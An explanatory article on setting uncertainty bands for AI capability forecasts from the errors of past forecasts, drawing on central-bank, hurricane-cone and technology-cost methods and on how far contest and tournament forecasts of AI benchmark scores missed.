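# Setting uncertainty bands for AI capability forecasts from past forecasting errors

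## What is an error-based uncertainty band, and how is a forecast scored?

An error-based uncertainty band is a range around a forecast whose width is based on how wrong earlier forecasts of the same kind were. Central banks and weather services routinely use such bands. Forecasters of AI capabilities usually choose the range by judgement or take it from a fitted curve instead.

Forecasts of AI capabilities can miss by a lot. In August 2021 a research group paid professional forecasters, through the platform Hypermind, to predict the best AI system's score on MATH by the end of June 2022. MATH is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. Its tasks are problems from mathematics competitions, and a system's score is the percentage it solves. The best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters' central prediction was 12.7%, and the actual result was 50.3%.

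Suppose the same people now forecast next year's score, and we want to put a range around their number. Asking them for one may not be enough, because the outcome landed far out in the tail of the range they gave in 2021. The alternative is to use their miss, 37.6 percentage points, as a first measurement of how wrong such forecasts get. One miss is very little evidence. If the next error is as likely to be larger as smaller, a band of plus or minus 37.6 points will contain the outcome only half the time. But each forecast that comes due adds another error to the record.

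### Where a range can come from

Central banks have faced the same choice. Reifschneider and Tulip (2017), in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, distinguish three sources for a range: the forecaster's judgement, model simulations, and the errors of past forecasts. Ranges from judgement or from a model are stated ranges, and both kinds tend to be too narrow, for different reasons.

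The problem with setting bands by judgement is overconfidence. Psychologists find it in experts as well as laypeople, and Reifschneider and Tulip note that it persists even in people who have been thoroughly warned about it. Moore's *When Less Confidence Leads to Better Results* describes a study in which Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked chief financial officers of American companies for ranges that should have contained stock market returns about 80% of the time. The ranges contained them less than a third of the time. Professional economic forecasters show a similar gap. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), a study of 16,559 forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American panel, found that forecasters were 53% confident but correct 23% of the time.

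The same survey suggests that people tend to state ranges that are too narrow at horizons of a year or more, but not at shorter ones. The horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to (about ten months for the MATH forecast). In Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), Marco Del Negro of the New York Federal Reserve compared the forecasters' squared errors with the variance they had stated. One to two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times the stated variance, so the ranges should have been about 1.4 to 2 times as wide. At horizons under a year, the ranges were, if anything, too wide. The long-horizon estimates are noisy, and those for inflation are compatible with no overconfidence at all.

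A model's range has a different weakness because it depends on the model being right. An analyst fits a curve to past data, measures the scatter around it, and uses a formula to estimate how much scatter to expect some steps ahead. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, points out that analysts who do this treat the fitted model as true, although they usually picked it because it fitted those same data best. He cites the statistician David Draper, who assessed ten econometric models that economists had proposed for predicting the oil price from data up to 1980. The models' forecasts for 1990 often differed greatly, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper's audit suggested that an analyst who trusts a single model would count only about 20% of the total uncertainty.

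Oil is an extreme case, but ordinary prediction intervals are also too narrow. In *Prediction intervals too narrow* (R-bloggers, 2014), the statistician Rob Hyndman reports from his own test on held-back data that 95% intervals from a common family of smoothing models may contain only 71% to 87% of outcomes. The formula for these intervals leaves out, among other things, uncertainty about whether the process behind the data will continue as before. For a trend in AI capabilities, that may well be the largest source of uncertainty.

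An error-based uncertainty band is built from the errors of past forecasts, so it doesn't assume that the forecasting model is right or that forecasters can judge their own uncertainty. *Empirical prediction intervals revisited* (Lee and Scholtes, 2013) describes the method. The forecaster takes past forecasts with the same horizon as the new one and subtracts each from its outcome to get its error. Adding the 5th and 95th percentiles of those errors to the new forecast gives the two ends of a 90% band. If those percentiles are −5 and +20 points, a new forecast of 40% gets a band from 35% to 60%.

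The band in that example is lopsided because the earlier forecasts were usually too low, and the method corrects for this as well as for their scatter. The errors must come from outcomes that the forecaster had not yet seen. The scatter left around a fitted curve is not a substitute because it tends to be smaller. Chatfield cites neural networks whose errors were typically about twice as large on new data as on the data used to fit them.

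Lee and Scholtes prove that, given enough data, such a band contains the intended share of outcomes however the forecasts were made, including by human judgement. Their proof requires the process generating the outcomes to stay statistically stable, which is a demanding condition for AI. In their simulations the method was fairly robust with more than 120 observations, but no AI benchmark has lasted long enough to supply close to 120 yearly outcomes. The band also reflects average past conditions, so it is no wider in a turbulent year than in a quiet one unless someone adjusts it by hand.

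### Coverage and width

Judging 90% bands takes many forecasts, because one outcome is not enough. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their bands. If 18 of 20 outcomes fall inside their 90% bands, coverage is 90%, as it should be. Calibration is the equivalent test for probabilities. If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% chance, about seven should happen.

Another check is where the outcome fell in the forecast distribution. In *AI forecasting two years in*, the contest's organiser reported that, a year after the big miss on MATH, the new MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of the organiser's own forecast. The result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell at the 66th. Two such outcomes prove little about calibration, but a run of outcomes above the 95th percentile would soon show that the forecasts were miscalibrated.

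A band from 0 to 100% around next year's MATH score will always contain the outcome, but it is useless, so scoring has to count width as well as coverage. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes preferring the narrowest forecast among those that are calibrated.

They show why with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew an average from a bell curve and then an outcome scattered around that average. One forecaster knew each round's average, while another ignored it and gave the long-run spread of outcomes every time. Their 90% intervals covered 90.0% and 90.7% of outcomes, so they would have seemed equally good to anyone checking only coverage, but the informed forecaster's intervals were 3.29 units wide and the other's were 4.65.

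The same trade-off appears in real data, in a comparison that includes an error-based band. At a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington, the crudest forecast of wind speed two hours ahead is the latest speed. Gneiting and colleagues built a band around this forecast from the same rule's 19 most recent errors. Over 5,136 forecasts, the 90% bands covered 89.2% of outcomes, which is about right, but their average width was 7.5 metres per second. A purpose-built model that used readings from nearby weather towers produced 90% bands averaging 5.3 metres per second, with coverage of 88.4%. The error-based bands were wide because the forecast they were built around was crude.

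### Two scores

For yes-or-no questions, the usual score is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the probability and the outcome. The outcome is coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. For comparison, the forecasting platform Metaculus notes that always saying 50% scores exactly 0.25 and picking probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average.

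A Brier score depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as the forecaster's skill. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to events that happen 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but still averages 0.21. If the events happen 95% of the time, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 95% averages about 0.05. Comparing Brier scores across different sets of questions is therefore risky.

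Many AI questions ask for a number instead, and for these there is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It extends the Brier score to a whole distribution. Take every possible threshold on the scale and turn the forecast into a yes-or-no forecast there: will the result be at most 20%? At most 21%? Work out the squared gap at each threshold, and add them all up along the scale. In symbols, for a forecast F and an outcome x,

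CRPS(F, x) = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy,

where F(y) is the forecast probability of a result no higher than y, and 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 for thresholds at or above the outcome and 0 below it. The answer comes in the units of the thing forecast. For a single number with no range around it, CRPS is just the size of the miss.

Some invented forecasts for the June 2022 MATH result show how the score behaves:

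| Forecast | CRPS, given the outcome of 50.3% |
|---|---|
| 12.7% exactly, with no range | 37.6 points |
| Anywhere from 5% to 20%, equally likely | 35.3 points |
| Anywhere from 0 to 100%, equally likely | 8.3 points |
| Anywhere from 40% to 60%, equally likely | 1.7 points |

Under CRPS, a forecast that admits total ignorance scores four times better than a confident miss and five times worse than a narrow range in the right place. This is desirable, and it makes CRPS hard to game by widening the band. For questions on different scales, Metaculus first rescales each question's range to run from 0 to 1, which makes CRPS roughly comparable with the Brier score.

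### Which units to measure errors in

Pooling the errors of different forecasts requires a unit in which equal errors are roughly equally surprising. Percentage points are a bad choice. If one forecast is 2% and the result is 4%, while another forecast is 50% and the result is 52%, both miss by two points. But the first system solved twice as many problems as the forecaster expected, while the second solved only slightly more.

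Measuring errors in log-odds fixes most of this. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0 and scores near 0% or 100% are spread far apart. The gap between 2% and 4% then counts as an error of 0.71, about nine times the error of 0.08 for the gap between 50% and 52%.

Using log-odds also keeps a band between 0% and 100%. Adding the MATH miss of 37.6 points to a forecast of 80% puts the top of the band at 117.6%, which no system can score. In log-odds the same miss is 1.94, and applying it in both directions from 80% gives a band from 37% to 97%. Converting the band back to percentages doesn't change its coverage. Chatfield makes this point for logarithms, where a 95% interval on the transformed scale is still a 95% interval in the original units, though no longer symmetric.

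Log-odds are less reliable for scores near 100%. A rise from 99% to 99.5% counts for about as much as one from 2% to 4%, but if a few answers in the benchmark's key are wrong, that half point may be noise. Log-odds are also undefined for scores of exactly 0% or 100%.

Plain logarithms are enough for quantities that have no ceiling and grow by multiplication, such as training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into making a model) and the METR time horizon. The time horizon, measured by the research organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. It is unrelated to the horizon of a forecast. If a forecaster expects a time horizon of two hours and the result is four, the error is one doubling, or 0.69 in natural logarithms. Expecting ten hours and getting twenty is the same error,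 although the difference in hours is five times as large.

Errors in forecasts of when a milestone will happen should be measured in years. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions as hits or misses after one year, and the misses in its *Predictions* are mostly about timing. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. "Miss" is a fair grade under a one-year rule, but it treats a prediction that came true a few years late like one that never came true. Measuring the error in years keeps the difference. For AI milestones it is convenient to count years early as positive, so that a positive error means faster progress than forecast, as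 it does for scores. If a milestone is overdue and still has not happened, we know only the minimum number of years it will be late.

Several kinds of AI forecast have left a record that can be scored in these units. Contests and panels ask a chosen group the same questions with fixed dates, as Hypermind did with MATH. Expert surveys ask AI researchers when they expect machines to manage various tasks, so their errors are mostly measured in years. On platforms such as Metaculus, a large community enters and revises probabilities. In prediction markets, traders buy and sell contracts whose prices serve as probabilities. Analysts also extrapolate past trends in benchmark scores, compute or METR time horizons, and anyone can rerun these extrapolations on old data to see how far off they would have been.

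## How do other fields turn past errors into bands?

Central banks, hurricane forecasters and researchers who study technology costs all build bands from past errors, but their records differ greatly. A hurricane centre collects many errors in a season, while a central bank gets only a few a year. For most technologies, nobody kept old forecasts.

### The Federal Reserve's method

Every quarter, participants in the Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, publish projections of economic growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates. Since late 2007 the Committee has also published the typical size of past errors in such projections. Reifschneider and Tulip describe how it calculates these figures.

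The first step is to collect forecasts. The Committee's own record is too limited, because for many years its projections extended at most a year and a half ahead, compared with roughly four years now. It has also changed its measure of inflation several times. So the method adds five other sources: the Federal Reserve Board's staff, the Congressional Budget Office, the President's administration, and two surveys of mostly private forecasters (Blue Chip and the Survey of Professional Forecasters).

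Next, the method sorts the errors by variable, by horizon and by the quarter in which the forecast came out. The quarter matters because a forecaster in December has seen much more of the year's data than one in March. Within each group, the method computes every forecaster's root mean squared error, or RMSE, over the past twenty years. This is the square root of the average squared error, so a few big misses count for more than many small ones. The benchmark is the average of the forecasters' RMSEs. The window moves forward each year. For example, the projections of June 2016 used errors for 1996 to 2015.

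For forecasts published in the third quarter, that window gives these benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Forecast of | Current year | Next year | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in real GDP | 1.26 | 1.96 | 2.05 | 2.10 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.31 | 1.14 | 1.63 | 1.96 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Three-month interest rate | 0.54 | 1.69 | 2.21 | 2.63 |

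The band is the new forecast plus or minus one RMSE. If the Committee projects unemployment of 5% for next year, the band runs from 3.9% to 6.1%. For the same projection three years ahead, it runs from 3% to 7%, which is roughly the difference between a boom and a recession. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, 68% of outcomes will fall within one RMSE. Reifschneider and Tulip round this to "about 70 percent" because the data can't support more precision.

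Participants then say whether uncertainty is now higher than, lower than or similar to the average of the past twenty years, and whether the risks lean upward, lean downward or are balanced. Their answers don't change the width of the band, so readers get a band based on past errors and a separate judgement about whether those errors are a good guide this time.

The Reserve Bank of Australia gets a 70% band without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. It ranks the past errors and, when there are twenty, runs the band from the 4th to the 17th. Reifschneider and Tulip prefer the RMSE, partly because it varies less from sample to sample. With either method, 70% is a sensible target for a record this short, because the ends of a 90% band would depend on the one or two worst misses in twenty years.

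The Federal Reserve also centres its band on the forecast, even where past forecasts tended to err in one direction. Forecasts of short-term interest rates thirteen quarters ahead were on average 1.8 points too high, which is hard to attribute to chance. The percentile method that Lee and Scholtes describe would have shifted the whole band down. Reifschneider and Tulip argue against a correction because forecasters who want to be accurate should learn from their mistakes. Their argument is reasonable for growth and inflation, where the average error may just be noise, but less convincing for interest rates, which forecasters had been overpredicting since the mid-1980s.

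A second difficulty is that interest rates can't fall far below zero. With an RMSE of 2.2 points, a forecast of 1% two years ahead gets a band that starts at −1.2%. The Committee could cut the band off near zero, but readers might then think it had ruled out negative rates.

### What the pooled errors show

Pooling the six sources makes sense only because they are about equally accurate. At the same horizon, their RMSEs typically differ by only one or two tenths of a point. The Committee can therefore use other forecasters' errors as a guide to its own.

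However, pooling forecasters' errors adds less information than it would if the errors were independent. The correlation between two forecasters' errors is typically between 0.85 and 0.98, because they see the same data and miss the same shocks. When six forecasters miss the same recession, their errors are closer to one independent observation than to six.

The benchmarks also show that forecasters know little about the economy a few years ahead. From 1996 to 2015, annual growth had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, while forecasts three years ahead had an RMSE of 2.1 points. Forecasting the period's average growth rate every time would therefore have been more accurate than the professional forecasts. Nobody knows that average in advance, but Tulip got similar results in earlier work using averages from before the forecasts.

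Bands from a model can be about as wide as bands from past errors. Reifschneider and Tulip compared their benchmarks, which are based on past errors, with 70% intervals from simulations of the Federal Reserve's main economic model and found similar widths. Past errors implied somewhat more uncertainty about unemployment and interest rates, and somewhat less about inflation. A well-studied model of a well-measured economy can apparently produce bands close to those from past errors, but the past errors were needed to show this.

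### How 2008 and the inflation after 2020 tested the bands

The method's weak point is the choice of which years of past errors to use. Errors in American economic forecasts shrank a great deal in the mid-1980s. The RMSE of the Federal Reserve staff's growth forecasts was about 40% smaller after 1984 than before. With the financial crisis, errors for growth and unemployment rose substantially, while those for inflation hardly changed. Someone who applied the method just before the crisis would have drawn narrower bands for growth and unemployment than someone who applied it afterwards.

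Using a twenty-year window that contains one financial crisis means assuming that such a crisis happens every twenty years. If crises are rarer than that, the bands are too wide, and if they are more common, the bands are too narrow. Twenty years of data isn't enough to tell how often crises happen. Some banks adjust the errors by hand. The European Central Bank, for example, drops errors larger than two standard deviations, which makes its bands more reliable in ordinary years but less reliable in disasters.

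From late 2007 onwards, 72% of the Committee's errors on growth, 78% on unemployment and 75% on inflation fell within one RMSE, close to the intended 70%. This is weak evidence because the errors overlap and the effective sample is small. A band whose width already reflects the crisis will also cover it better than one drawn in 2007. The misses on growth and unemployment fell mostly on one side, and most of that imbalance came from forecasts made between 2007 and 2009.

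In October 2007, before the worst of the crisis, a large majority of participants already rated growth and unemployment as more uncertain than usual, and they continued to do so until March 2013. These verbal judgements were a timely warning, but they didn't show how much wider the band should be.

After 2020, inflation errors grew too. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, compared seven central banks and found that forecasting had worsened at all of them, including the Federal Reserve, with the pandemic and the inflation that followed. According to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), British inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 points above the forecasts of mid-2021. The Bank's inflation errors had been small for most of its recent history, so a band built from them was too narrow to include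 a miss of that size. For comparison, the RMSE of American inflation forecasts a year or more ahead was about one point.

The Bank's staff estimate that the later rise in energy prices explains about half of the peak error, and that other global factors explain most of the rest. They also compared the Bank's forecasts with a survey of outside forecasters and several statistical models. None of these alternatives would have been more accurate over the decade, and all of them became less accurate after 2020.

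A rolling window includes such a shock late and then keeps it for years. The misses of 2008 and 2009 will keep the Federal Reserve's bands wider until the late 2020s, regardless of how turbulent the economy is by then. Adaptive methods are meant to shorten the delay by widening a band soon after outcomes start to fall outside it.

### The hurricane cone

The US National Hurricane Center can use a much shorter window, five years, because it issues several forecasts a day for each storm and so has plenty of errors at every horizon. It uses these errors to draw the white cone on American weather maps that shows where the centre of a storm will probably go.

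The National Hurricane Center bases its forecast cone on the errors of its official forecasts over five years. An error is the distance between the forecast position of the storm's centre and its actual position. For each of eight horizons, from 12 hours to five days, the Center finds the distance that two-thirds of the errors stayed within and draws a circle of that radius around the new forecast position. The Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* explains that the cone is the area these circles sweep out along the forecast track. This method doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve.

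The rule has barely changed since 2008, when an archived definition used the same two-thirds threshold and five-year window. The data change each year, so the cone shrinks whenever the newest season has smaller errors than the one that drops out. The National Hurricane Center reports that the 2026 Atlantic cone, which uses errors from 2021 to 2025, is about 4–8% smaller than the 2025 cone. Better forecasts therefore narrow the bands without anyone having to decide how much credit the forecasters deserve.

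In 2026 the Center is also testing a cone made of ellipses, described in its *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic*. A storm can miss its forecast position because it moves faster or slower than expected, or because it veers to one side. An ellipse can show different amounts of uncertainty for these two errors, which a circle can't. Similarly, a forecast of an AI milestone can be right about what will happen and wrong about when.

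The cone has two limits that apply to error-based bands in general. All storms in the same ocean basin and season get circles of the same size, whether the storm is easy or hard to predict. The outcome also falls outside a two-thirds band a third of the time, which many people don't expect. Robbie Berg of the Hurricane Center told PreventionWeb, a site about disaster risk, that people were surprised when a hurricane moved outside the cone. Forecasters need to state a band's coverage next to it, or readers will assume the outcome is almost certain to fall inside.

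### Technology costs: building a record from old data

Researchers without a file of old forecasts can generate them by hindcasting. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) applied a fixed forecasting rule to the data available up to a past date, then compared the result with what came next. This gives thousands of errors at once, but nobody made these forecasts at the time, so the errors measure the rule's accuracy rather than the judgement of people working then.

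The rule comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Many technologies follow a looser version, in which cost falls by a roughly constant percentage a year. Let y be the natural logarithm of the cost. Farmer and Lafond's model is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Its important feature is that shocks are permanent. If costs fall less than expected this year, the model does not expect them to catch up with the old trend line next year. They simply continue from the new level. A straight line fitted to the data assumes the opposite, and on average it forecast less accurately, especially over short horizons.

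To forecast τ years ahead, take the average yearly change over the last m years and extend it. Two things can then go wrong. The first is that τ new shocks will arrive, each with variance K², which together contribute K²τ. The second is that the estimated drift is itself off. An average of m yearly changes has variance K²/m, and extending it over τ years multiplies the mistake by τ and the variance by τ². Adding the two parts gives

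error variance = K² (τ + τ²/m).

The second term hardly matters when the record is long, but it soon becomes the larger one when the record is short. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record, so for a trend estimated from only five yearly changes, uncertainty about the trend matters as much at a five-year horizon as all future shocks combined. The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few years, which multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or two when m is 5.

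Dividing each error by the technology's own K makes errors comparable across very different technologies, so errors for transistors and beer can be pooled. Farmer and Lafond collected cost data for 66 technologies and kept the 53 with a statistically significant improvement, including computer memory, DNA sequencing, solar panels and many industrial chemicals. They made 6,391 hindcasts, each based on five yearly changes and looking up to twenty years ahead.

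The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks are correlated from one year to the next, so a good year tends to follow a good year. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter θ that carries part of each year's shock into the next. With θ = 0.63, the model matched the size and distribution of the errors.

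The fit is good, but it is not quite a successful prediction, because they chose 0.63 to match the errors. When they estimated θ from the individual cost series, they got about 0.25, which their tests reject as too low. They suspect that the series are too short to estimate it well. The formula gave the right shape for the bands, but the width had to come from the record of errors. A band based on the simple formula alone would have been too narrow by a factor of about 1.4.

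Uncertainty was greater for technologies that improved faster. The log cost of solar panels fell by 0.10 a year with a K of 0.15, while that of DNA sequencing fell by 0.84 a year with a K of 0.83. Errors taken from a slow technology would therefore give far too narrow a band for a fast one. Old data also stayed useful, which is more encouraging than the Federal Reserve's experience. Longer records, up to sixteen years, reduced the errors about as much as one would expect if the process were stable.

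Farmer and Lafond's published error distribution also has a selection problem. They dropped 13 technologies whose costs did not clearly fall over the full period, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave nuclear power out, and for decades American forecasts of its cost were too low by a factor of about three. Because the distribution describes technologies that did improve, it probably understates the risk that a promising trend will not continue.

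### A worked example: solar panels to 2030

In 2013 solar panels cost 82 cents per watt of capacity. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes in log cost, with mean μ = −0.10 and standard deviation K = 0.15. 2030 is 17 years later, so the expected change in log cost is 17 × (−0.10) = −1.7. The central forecast is 82 × e⁻¹·⁷, or about 15 cents per watt.

For the band, start with the simple formula. The bracket is 17 + 17²/33 = 25.8. Multiplying by K² gives a variance of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.76. Letting shocks carry over from year to year replaces the bracket with

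[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²),

which comes to 47.4 for θ = 0.63. The standard deviation rises to 1.03. A 90% band extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, or 1.70 in log cost, which means multiplying and dividing the central forecast by about 5.5.

The same arithmetic for three horizons gives these forecasts, in cents per watt:

| Year | Central forecast | 90% band, independent shocks | 90% band, θ = 0.63 |
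|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 74 | 58 to 95 | 58 to 95 |
| 2018 | 50 | 28 to 90 | 23 to 108 |
| 2030 | 15 | 4 to 52 | 3 to 82 |

Allowing for runs of good and bad years makes no visible difference to the band one year ahead but makes it much wider seventeen years ahead. The top of the wider band for 2030 is 82 cents, the price of solar panels in 2013. So after three decades of steadily falling prices, the model still implied about a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

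In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) tested bands based on past errors, using published projections of prices, production and consumption from the US Energy Information Administration's Annual Energy Outlook. The Outlook conveys uncertainty through alternative scenarios. The researchers fitted a bell curve to past errors and used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) to compare it with the scenarios on later outcomes. The bell curve generally did better. The spread of the scenarios was a poor guide to how far outcomes would differ from the forecast, though scenarios can still explain why they might differ.

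### The case against: the Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England has published bands around its forecasts since 1992. Its fan charts surround the central forecast with bands that widen further into the future. The innermost band should contain the outcome about 30% of the time, and the whole fan 90%. In 2023 the Bank's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting, and he recommended abolishing the charts.

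At the time of the review, the Bank based the width of the fans on its own forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to those from 2020. The Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, could then adjust the fans. It rarely changed the width, but it often tilted a fan up or down to show where it saw the greater risk.

Most of Bernanke's criticism concerns these adjustments. From interviews and from watching the Committee at work, he concluded that the adjustments had little or no grounding in data and gave a false sense of precision. He calls the use of past errors "a defensible first step" and suggests that the Bank publish the distribution of those errors instead of the charts. So the review is better evidence against using judgement to adjust a statistical band than against measuring errors.

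However, some of his objections do apply to error-based bands. They don't account for changes in the forecasting process, the structure of the economy or the kinds of shock that hit it. Separate charts for inflation, growth and unemployment also don't show how the three are linked, since a shock that pushes inflation out of its band may well push growth out too. Most of the journalists and market participants Bernanke interviewed thought the charts were of little use for communication, and the media rarely showed them.

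The Bank's record is also harder to use because its forecasts are conditional. They assume that interest rates will follow market prices and that the government will do what it has announced, even when the Committee expects otherwise. In August 2022 the Bank forecast high inflation and a long recession on the assumption that the government would not help households with their energy bills, although most people expected that it would. When such a forecast misses, part of the error comes from an assumption that most people already expected to be wrong. A forecaster who does not make that assumption should not use the Bank's past errors without adjusting for it.

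Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found the inflation fans relatively well calibrated and the growth fans less so. They also tested quantile regressions, which estimate the percentiles of the outcome from current economic conditions, so the band can widen or tilt as conditions change. The regressions forecast better than the fans in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes.

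The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all of Bernanke's recommendations, but said it would need to consider carefully whether scenarios could replace its fan charts. In October 2025 it decided to keep the fan charts for now. Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025), in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, explain that the charts will be based on historical errors and that the Committee will describe the balance of risks in words instead of adjusting the fans. Basing the charts on past errors alone brings the Bank close to the Federal Reserve's approach. In November 2025, Bailey (2025), in *Monetary Policy Press Conference*, presented a new version of the Bank's quarterly report with detailed scenarios alongside the central projection.

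## How far off were contest and panel forecasts of AI benchmark scores?

Since 2021, four projects have asked groups of people for numerical forecasts of AI progress by fixed dates, and enough of those dates have passed to measure some errors. No record of AI forecasts is as long as the twenty-year record behind the Federal Reserve's bands. The forecasters usually underestimated progress, though not on every benchmark. Some of the errors were due as much to the timing of a single model release as to poor forecasting.

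### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised the contest that produced the MATH forecast of 12.7%. His group chose four benchmarks and offered $5,000 in prizes for each, spread over deadlines at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. Hypermind's forecasters entered probability distributions in August and September 2021. Professional forecasters like these typically earn money under a rule that rewards honest probabilities, so they had a reason to make their ranges wide enough.

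Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, test language models. A third, adversarial CIFAR-10, tests whether a system still recognises small photographs after someone has altered them to fool it. The last, Something Something v2, tests whether a system can recognise actions in short videos.

For June 2022, the central forecasts were 57.1% on MMLU, 70.4% on adversarial CIFAR-10 and 73.0% on the video benchmark. The best MMLU score was about 68%, far into the tail of the forecast distribution, like the MATH result. Progress was a little faster than forecast on video and slower on adversarial CIFAR-10, but the forecasters had given both outcomes a reasonable chance. Both of the big misses were on language models, so the contest isn't evidence that people underestimate progress in every area of AI.

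The size of the MATH miss also depends on timing. The record of 50.3% came from Minerva, a language model whose developers published the result on the day of the deadline. A day earlier the best score was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, with an error in log-odds of about −0.7 instead of +1.94. Benchmark records jump when someone releases a new model, so a forecast can be right about the pace over several years and still miss badly on a particular day. A band has to be wide enough to allow for these jumps.

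Hypermind's software may explain some of the misses, because it capped the standard deviation on some questions and so kept people from entering very wide ranges. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that, without the cap, his 90% range for MMLU would have included the result. But he hadn't reached the cap on MATH, and he thought that result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even with better software.

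Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score. Their software had no such limits. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

Machine-learning researchers would probably not have made better forecasts. Steinhardt was surprised in 2021 that Hypermind's forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, because most humans would score below that. He suspected that the typical researcher expected even less progress than he did, although nobody had collected researchers' forecasts in advance.

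Some forecasters did better in the next round. In July 2022, about two weeks after the Minerva result, Steinhardt published his own distributions for June 2023, and the MATH and MMLU outcomes fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles. The Metaculus community gave similar forecasts and did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer than either. Their MATH range was fairly narrow and contained the outcome, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution, even though they had just seen a large miss.

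The recorded score also depends on which results the organisers count. The official MATH result for June 2023 was 69.6%. The researchers who set that record also had a method that scored about ten points higher, but they had trained it on data that the contest didn't allow. Counting it would have raised the result by about half a unit of log-odds, roughly as much as the entire MMLU error in 2022. Pooled forecasting errors therefore include the effects of such rules.

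### The Persuasion Tournament

Hypermind's crowd might have been the wrong people to ask. A 2022 tournament allows a comparison between specialists and skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October that year with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

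Many of the 172 questions concern the distant future, but 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025. Four of these were about AI reaching a high level on a test. Besides MATH and MMLU they covered QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

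| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but less severely than Hypermind's forecasters did. If the figures for the three benchmarks are the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, the MMLU result was at about the 75th percentile for the experts and the 93rd for the superforecasters. A 90% band from the 5th to the 95th percentile would have contained all three scores for both groups. The Olympiad was the clear miss. A forecast of 2.3% for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.95, where the worst possible score is 1.

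Timing also helped the participants, because many of them revised their 2024 forecasts for MATH and MMLU after the Minerva result came out. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, barely above the score Minerva had just reached. By the end of the tournament, the AI experts' median was 80%. If the tournament had closed in June, its MATH forecasts would probably have been much less accurate.

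The experts did better on the AI questions, but not over all the resolved questions. The Institute found that the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance.

The climate questions suggest why. Both groups expected green technology to improve faster than it did, and here the experts were further off. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

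Perhaps specialists expect more from their own technology than outsiders do, and in AI higher expectations were closer to the truth. This is only a guess, because it rests on one tournament with different experts on each subject. Still, it is a reason to check the sign of errors from other technologies before borrowing them. The carbon capture forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high, so their errors were in the opposite direction from those on AI and much larger in proportion.

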